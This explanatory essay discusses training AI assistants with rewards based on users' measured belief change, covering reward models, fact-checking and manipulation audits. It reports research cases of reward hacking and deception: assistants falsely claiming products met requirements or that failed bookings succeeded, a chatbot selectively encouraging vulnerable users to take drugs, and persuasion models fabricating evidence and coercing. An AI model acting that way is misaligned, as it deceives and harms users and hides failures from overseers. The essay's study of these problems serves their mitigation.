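Another option is to use an early result to predict the late one. Medical researchers call the early result a *surrogate outcome*. For example, they use cholesterol levels to stand in for later heart disease. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to podcast recommendations at Spotify. The company wanted to recommend shows that people would keep listening to for 60 days, but waiting 60 days to learn about a new show was too slow.

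Their system learned from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. For a new show, it forecasts the 60-day result and revises the forecast as more data arrives. It also tracks how uncertain the forecast is, so it keeps trying shows that might turn out well. This worked better than relying only on early listening or waiting for the full result, and Spotify now uses the approach in its live recommender.

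A developer could similarly use answers from the next day to forecast answers a month later. But Spotify's system chooses among podcasts made by other people, whereas an assistant writes the conversation it is rewarded for, so it could learn to produce changes in belief that soon fade. The developer would still need to collect some answers after a month for each new version of the assistant, to check that the forecast holds.

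Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the later outcome instead. They trained shopping assistants on feedback from a simulated customer, who couldn't see the products' features and had to rely on the assistant. When the customer gave feedback immediately, training raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the purchases. One assistant falsely claimed that two products met the customer's requirement for 8K resolution. When the customer saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement, before giving feedback, satisfaction and real value both rose.

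This works because an assistant can't change a television's resolution by describing it differently. Simulating what a user will believe a week later is harder, because the assistant's words helped form that belief. A developer could still show a simulated user strong counterarguments before asking for the second rating. That might reveal which belief changes are fragile, but only tests with real users can show whether the simulation is accurate.

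### A model trained on survey answers

A *reward model* is trained to predict the reward, so the developer can score conversations without surveying anyone. TikTok similarly scores videos with a model that predicts survey answers, and the practice is common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which used surveys about individual items.

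Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model for belief change from 56,283 conversations in their first experiment. They paid their participants, and fewer than 4% left without giving a final rating. At the response rate in the hypothetical case, collecting 56,283 answers would take more than six million conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people only before and after the conversation, although they describe their model as predicting belief change "at each turn". They cut each transcript into partial conversations (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the final persuasive effect from each one. A seven-turn conversation that moved someone by 10 points would therefore supply seven training examples, each with the same 10-point result.

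The model can still learn something about individual replies. If conversations that open with a concrete example tend to end with larger changes, the model will learn to predict a larger change after that kind of opening. The team also trained it to predict the user's next message, whether the user would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the user would rate the conversation. These tasks were meant to keep the model from fitting the training data too closely.

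During later conversations, a persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. The team did not use the reward model's scores to retrain the persuading model. The table shows how many points out of 100 this selection added to the persuasive effect.

| Persuading models | Effect without the reward model | Added by the reward model |
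|---|---|---|
| Open models that the team had trained for general chat | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Models as supplied by their developers | 9.8 | 0.63 |

For the smaller of the two open models, selection raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The developers' models gained much less (−0.08 points in one experiment and +0.80 in the other). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more uniform candidates, which left the reward model less to choose from. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

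So survey answers can teach a model to recognise more persuasive replies. But the model learned to predict only immediate change, and most of that change had faded in the group the team recontacted a month later. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when thousands of training steps push an assistant towards replies the reward model scores highly. Even under selection, the accuracy of the open models' claims fell slightly, which the next section discusses.

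### How well models predict belief change

Shen and colleagues tested four language models without training them for the task. They gave each model a conversation, the belief statement and the participant's first rating, and had it predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and the rank correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.44. Adding the participants' demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

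The predictions were less accurate than these correlations suggest. The models' typical errors were 20 to 22 points, while always guessing the average change would give a typical error of about 22, the standard deviation of the actual changes. Some of the correlation may also come from regression to the mean, because the models saw the first rating.

However, a low correlation with single survey answers doesn't make a reward model useless, because those answers are noisy too. If half the variance in measured change were noise, measured change would correlate with the real change in belief at about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5). A model that correlates at 0.46 with measured change could then correlate at about 0.65 with real change, nearly as well as the user's own answers do. This assumes the model's errors are unrelated to the noise in the answers, which the first rating makes doubtful.

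Averages are easier to predict than individual answers. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how often users would put a heart on the assistant's messages. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. Han and colleagues therefore recommend checking the score before releasing a new version, but warn that long-term outcomes can be much harder to predict. Those ten versions had not been trained to win hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays reliable once an assistant is trained to raise it.

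Random errors in users' answers average out over many conversations, but a reward model's errors may not. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of reply, training will make the assistant produce more replies of that kind.

### Concessions can win reward again

The main objection to a reward model is that it uses the transcript, so it can reward the assistant for getting users to concede. Surveying users outside the conversation was meant to prevent this. People who say "you've changed my mind" have probably changed their minds more often than people who don't, so a model trained to predict survey answers from transcripts will learn to score conversations with concessions higher.

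Suppose users make a concession in 20% of the surveyed conversations. Their ratings rise by 12 points on average, while everyone else's rise by 3. The reward model learns both averages. The assistant then learns to press people until 80% concede, but the additional users who concede don't mean it, and their ratings still rise by only 3 points.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
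| Conversations with a concession | 20% | 80% |
| Average change predicted by the reward model | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Average change measured by the survey | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The predicted reward has more than doubled although the assistant is no more persuasive. The reward model was accurate when the developer trained it but became inaccurate because the assistant changed.

Han and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an assistant to earn hearts from users. Users often left a heart when a conversation ended, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After the strongest training for hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Real users left 28% more hearts, so the training had done more than raise the reward model's scores, but some of the new behaviour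 was not what Meta wanted from a helpful assistant.

One precaution is to remove the user's messages from the transcript given to the reward model. This hides the user's concessions, but the assistant's next reply may still reveal one ("I'm glad we agree"). It also removes the information needed to judge whether a reply addressed the user's doubts.

The developer could instead score each candidate reply before the user responds, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. This removes the direct reward for a concession, since all the candidates follow the same conversation and an earlier concession doesn't by itself favour one over another. But a reply that presses for agreement may still score well if such replies tended to come before larger belief changes in the training data.

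The developer can also retrain the reward model on newer answers. In the invented example, users who concede after training move by only 5.25 points on average, because most of their concessions are empty. Retraining would cut the extra reward for a concession from 9 points to 2.25, which would reduce but not remove the assistant's incentive to seek concessions.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) found a similar need for updates in a different task. A fixed reward model gave useful feedback early in training but became less reliable as the model it was scoring changed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes updating the reward model every few hundred steps, using new grades of the changing model's latest output. Those grades come from another AI model, so collecting them doesn't take a week, as it does with surveys.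 Using surveys to update the reward model every 500 steps of a 10,000-step training run would require about 20 rounds of answers. At a week per round, a run like Meta's, which took one or two days, would take about five months.

### Three uses of the survey

A developer can use the measured change in belief as the reward, as training data for a reward model, or as an occasional audit of an assistant trained with a reward that is easier to obtain. That other reward might come from a model that grades whether replies are accurate and address the user's reasons.

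| Use | Cost | What the assistant can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | One pair of answers for every conversation used in training, and a wait before each update | Ways to change survey answers without changing beliefs, such as making users eager to please |
| Training data for a reward model | Perhaps tens of thousands of pairs at first, then more for each update | Weaknesses of the survey, plus anything in a transcript that the reward model overrates, such as concessions |
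| Periodic audit | About 2,000 pairs to compare two versions, and a wait before each release | Weaknesses of the cheaper reward, until an audit reveals them |

Direct reward is the least exposed to concession harvesting, but 900 rewards per 100,000 conversations are probably too few to train on this way. Direct reward makes more sense for a service with a very large number of users, or for a final round of training on an assistant that is already good.

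A reward model makes much better use of scarce answers, because it can score every conversation immediately and compare several replies to the same message. It also creates the most ways to earn reward without changing beliefs. A developer who can't update the reward model regularly should probably use it only to choose among a few candidate replies, where it has less influence than in full training.

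An audit needs the fewest answers. At the rate in the invented case, comparing two versions would take about 218,000 conversations. The survey answers aren't used in training, so the assistant can't learn to influence them directly. Repeated audits create a milder form of the same problem, because the developer selects for high survey results. If 20 versions were equally good and each had 980 answers, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.9 points better than average by chance. The developer should retest the chosen version on new users.

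An audit is the sensible first step for most developers. Developers who then train a reward model should keep some survey answers out of its training data. If they set aside a random 300 of the 900, the average measured change would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is small enough to detect the gap between 10.2 and 4.8 in the concession example. A gap that large would be a reason to stop training until the developer has read the transcripts.

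## Checking how a measured change was brought about

Even if measurement were perfect, and a rise from 30 to 55 always meant that the user's belief had changed by 25 points, the ratings wouldn't show how the assistant caused the change. It could have summarised housing studies accurately, invented a study, or told the rent-cap user that only fools disagree. All three conversations would earn the same reward, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

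### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims that their models made to participants. A model with web access rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, which the team counted as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

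The most persuasive instruction told models to present plenty of facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

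The results for training were more mixed. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using a reward model to choose the replies of open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

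The last row shows the largest loss, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the two versions, so it is unclear what caused the loss. The first row is closest to the reward model a developer might use. Its loss is small, but choosing among candidate replies optimizes for the reward less strongly than full training does.

The team also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the effect from 9.4 to 15.9 points. The models would then make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. A user would hear six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

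Inaccurate claims may not be what persuades people. One model became no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no detectable effect beyond that of the total number of claims. Models that make many claims may run out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could penalize false claims without losing much persuasive effect.

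### Learning to manipulate the users who allow it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model began with ordinary safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations. In one, it tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

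In another situation, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers set up only 2% of these users to reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise this 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

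These users gave approval rather than ratings of a fixed statement, but rewarding belief change could create the same problem. Suppose one user in fifty raises their rating by 40 points when the assistant makes them feel stupid. If the assistant learns to do this only to those users, the average measured change rises by 0.8 points, which the developer could easily mistake for noise. The developer should therefore read the transcripts with the largest changes and compare results for different kinds of users, as well as checking the average.

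Williams, Carroll and colleagues did not test real users. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers.

In the courtroom experiment described earlier, Wei and colleagues rewarded models for belief change itself. After training, the models used over 25% more kinds of distorting or coercive tactics per case. They also invented more facts when selling a house or giving advice on nutrition, although they had trained only on trials.

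Outcome rewards don't always have this effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with a business incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before training, and rewarding it for the business outcome produced no clear increase. According to the paper, this result depends on how common the rewards were and how much training the model received. Still, the result suggests that a developer should measure manipulation in each new version of a model rather than assume it.

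### Reading the transcript

A separate model can check every factual claim in a conversation, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the result affects the reward, the developer must choose what to penalize. Suppose the assistant makes ten claims about rents and three are false. If the penalty depends on the *share* of false claims, the assistant can lower that share from 30% to 10% by adding twenty true but trivial statements. Penalizing the *number* of false claims prevents this, but it may lead the assistant to make fewer claims of any kind.

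An assistant can also mislead with true statements, for example by describing only the cities where rent caps went badly. A fact-check won't catch this, so a reviewer has to look for omissions and pressure as well.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked for manipulation in conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and members of the public. They distinguish manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which gives the person evidence and the chance to examine it. They used another model to check Gemini's replies for eight signs of manipulation, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one sign in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a hidden goal.

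This search covered conversations about public policy, where the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, but they show why a developer can't infer the method from the measured change. An assistant may manipulate people without changing their ratings, and the survey would not detect it.

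Wei and colleagues added the transcript check to the reward. For each kind of forbidden tactic a model used, they subtracted the reward it would have earned for moving the juror 30 points. The penalty reduced forbidden tactics per case by 57% for one model and 55% for the other, and worked better against coercion than against distortion. The models' average effect on the juror also grew by only about a quarter, far less than in training without the penalty, though that training used a plainer prompt.

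The same model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards, so some of the improvement may reflect tactics that it doesn't recognise. Williams, Carroll and colleagues saw a similar change when they used a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. A developer who penalises what one checker finds should use a different checker, or people, for the audit.

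Asking the assistant whether its claims were true is a poor way to check how it changed a belief. As training went on, the models in the courtroom experiment more often accepted invented evidence as real, especially when asked mid-argument. Wei and colleagues then trained the models to spot fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

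### Statements with a known answer

The developer can also include statements that can be checked against records, and see whether users' beliefs move toward the truth. For rent caps, these might come from official counts of homes in particular cities. Changing one detail, such as the year or the direction of the trend, turns a true statement into a false one of about the same length and style. Wei and colleagues made false examples this way for their fabrication-detection training.

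Agreement should rise on the true statements and fall on the false ones. In this hypothetical comparison, the assistant gets neutral instructions to help the user examine the topic.

| Version of the assistant | Change on true statements | Change on false statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | +8 | −6 | 14 |
| Newer | +14 | +5 | 9 |

The results on false statements show that the newer version has partly learned to make users agree with whatever they are discussing. A developer who looked only at the true statements would miss this and prefer the newer version.

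These statements can also supply the accuracy-based reward described earlier, but any used for training can't serve as an independent check. Even with a separate set, the assistant may learn to be careful about facts that anyone can look up and careless about contested questions. The therapy chatbot that misbehaved with only 2% of its users shows that a model can learn such distinctions. Good results on known facts are therefore necessary, but they don't guarantee that the assistant argues honestly about rent caps in general.

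### Can the user state the strongest objection?

After the follow-up rating, the form could ask, "What is the best argument against the view you now hold?" A user who has thought the question through should usually be able to answer, while one the assistant has merely worn down may not. For example, someone who has moved from 30 to 55 on rent caps might reply that a cap that exempts new buildings lets builders charge market rents, so new homes could replace the ones that landlords sell.

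It is worth checking how a belief changed, partly because people may not notice when they have adopted a model's reasoning. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who absorb an AI's arguments while believing that they reasoned independently. Such a person would sincerely report a change of mind, so measuring the belief through a separate channel or after a long delay would not reveal that the reasoning came from the AI.

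The developer should write a list of acceptable objections before the conversation and have a grader compare the answers with it. The grader shouldn't see the transcript or know which version of the assistant the user talked to. The baseline form needs a matching question, as with the ratings.

Many people hold well-founded beliefs without being able to name a good objection, and fluent writers will do better on this test. An assistant could also teach a weak objection that is easy to dismiss. The test is therefore more useful for comparing versions of an assistant than for judging one user. The persuasion experiments described here did not report using it, so we can only guess how well it separates persuasion from pressure.

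### What people do afterwards

Actions might be better evidence than ratings because they take more effort. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. Models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signatories only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

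Persuasion raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something neutral. It also increased support for the petitions. But the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

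These correlations are imprecise because there are so few versions. By a standard approximation, the second is compatible with values from about −0.6 to 0.8. Both correlations also compare versions of the conversation rather than individual people, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

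Behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether a belief has changed. If more users sign a petition against rent caps after discussing them with the assistant, the assistant may have mobilised people who already opposed caps. Users may also change their minds without signing. Monitoring behaviour is still useful because it can reveal an assistant that pushes people to act. Rewarding signatures would be a mistake, since training would then favour mobilising people over informing them.

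### Comparing the change with a deliberative poll

Many political questions have no known answer, and people disagree about which direction of change would be an improvement. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing the measured change with the change that occurs in a *deliberative poll*. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

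The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed the proposals with a model that was not told to persuade them, and the rest talked about travel.

Opinions tended to move in the same directions as in the polls, both on the proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and on those about AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such association, so regression to the mean or answering twice is less likely to explain the result.

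The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but did not test this explanation.

The case for this standard is that people can accept a fair procedure without agreeing on its outcome. Participants in a deliberative poll hear from opponents and learn relevant facts, and no single party controls the discussion. If an assistant moved opinion in the opposite direction from such a poll on many proposals, it would be worth finding out why.

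But as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. They add that the polls come from a Western democratic tradition, that they covered only Americans, and that their results go out of date. AI models also learn from much of the same expert writing that informs the briefing materials, so agreement between the two may reflect shared sources as well as good reasoning. An assistant could also use invented statistics to move people in the same direction as a poll.

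The standard is defensible as a way to flag possible bad influence, but much weaker as evidence that influence was good. Hewitt and colleagues say developers should not use it as a training target. An assistant trained on it could learn which way each poll went and push users in that direction, without any of the deliberation that gave the polls their authority.

### Should belief change earn a reward at all?

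The first argument for a reward is that assistants change people's beliefs anyway. The models in the benchmark experiment were not told to persuade, yet 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Self-reports are unreliable, as earlier sections showed, but the ratings of the people who discussed the proposals also moved more than those of the travel group. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) likewise warns that an AI's answers can strengthen or weaken people's convictions without anyone intending it.

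If a developer rewards users' approval instead of belief change, training may favour agreeing with users, and someone with a harmful false belief will keep it. The debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues show that conversation can reduce such beliefs. If a developer can identify the truth, it seems odd to reward an assistant for being pleasant but never for helping someone correct a false belief. Penalties also reduce bad tactics, as in the courtroom experiment. When Wei and colleagues combined penalties with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, their small models balanced persuasion and good conduct about as well as GPT-5.5.

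The case for only monitoring belief change, rather than rewarding it, is that a reward would train the assistant to use whatever changes beliefs, including methods that the developer's checks don't cover. Without a reward, persuasion is a side effect of answering questions, and the developer can look for it and correct it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes how a system that knows its users well could gradually shift their preferences while appearing to serve them. Small shifts across millions of users could change public opinion even if each person's rating barely moved.

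Rewarding an assistant for moving users towards a chosen side also raises an objection of principle. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose, with inquiry in the Socratic tradition, in which people change their views without losing ownership of them. A reward for movement towards a chosen side fits the description of rhetoric. The assistant loses reward even when the rent-cap user is right to stay at 30, so it is not inquiring with them.

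Much of this dispute depends on whether the developer knows the right answer and whether the checks keep working once a model is trained against them. On contested questions such as rent caps, the developer doesn't know the answer, and the case for monitoring only is much stronger. When the developer does know the answer, rewarding accuracy and penalizing bad methods is worth trying, as long as some of the checks stay out of training. The evidence that such checks keep working is still weak, because it comes mainly from small models and simulated listeners.

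### What users agree to

Participants in persuasion experiments consent to take part, but often without knowing the purpose. Akbulut and colleagues told some participants that they were testing an investment platform, and invited others to donate to non-profits that didn't exist. Afterwards, every participant received an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also debriefed everyone in the petition study. An assistant's users have no point at which the experiment ends and someone explains it to them.

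Agreeing to answer surveys is also different from agreeing to be persuaded. The rent-cap user asked the assistant to test their view, so it was reasonable for the assistant to argue with them, but someone who asks how to word a letter to their landlord hasn't asked for that. The clearest arrangement is to let users choose, before filling in the baseline form, whether the assistant should challenge their view or just answer questions.

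A general warning gives limited protection. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias. The law may not prevent such shifts either. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A shift of a few points on a question about housing probably wouldn't qualify.

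The users who fill in the forms also cannot consent for everyone else, because training changes the assistant for all its users, including those who declined the survey. A habit learned in one setting can spread to others, as it did when models that learned to invent evidence in court went on to do so when selling houses. The developer should therefore also run the transcript checks on ordinary conversations, in which nobody asked the assistant to challenge them.

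If the fact-check finds that the assistant gave the rent-cap user a false figure, the developer should correct the figure at once, give the conversation the lowest reward in its group, and do without the answer to the delayed follow-up question. Waiting a week to see whether the belief lasts would leave the user misinformed for that week.
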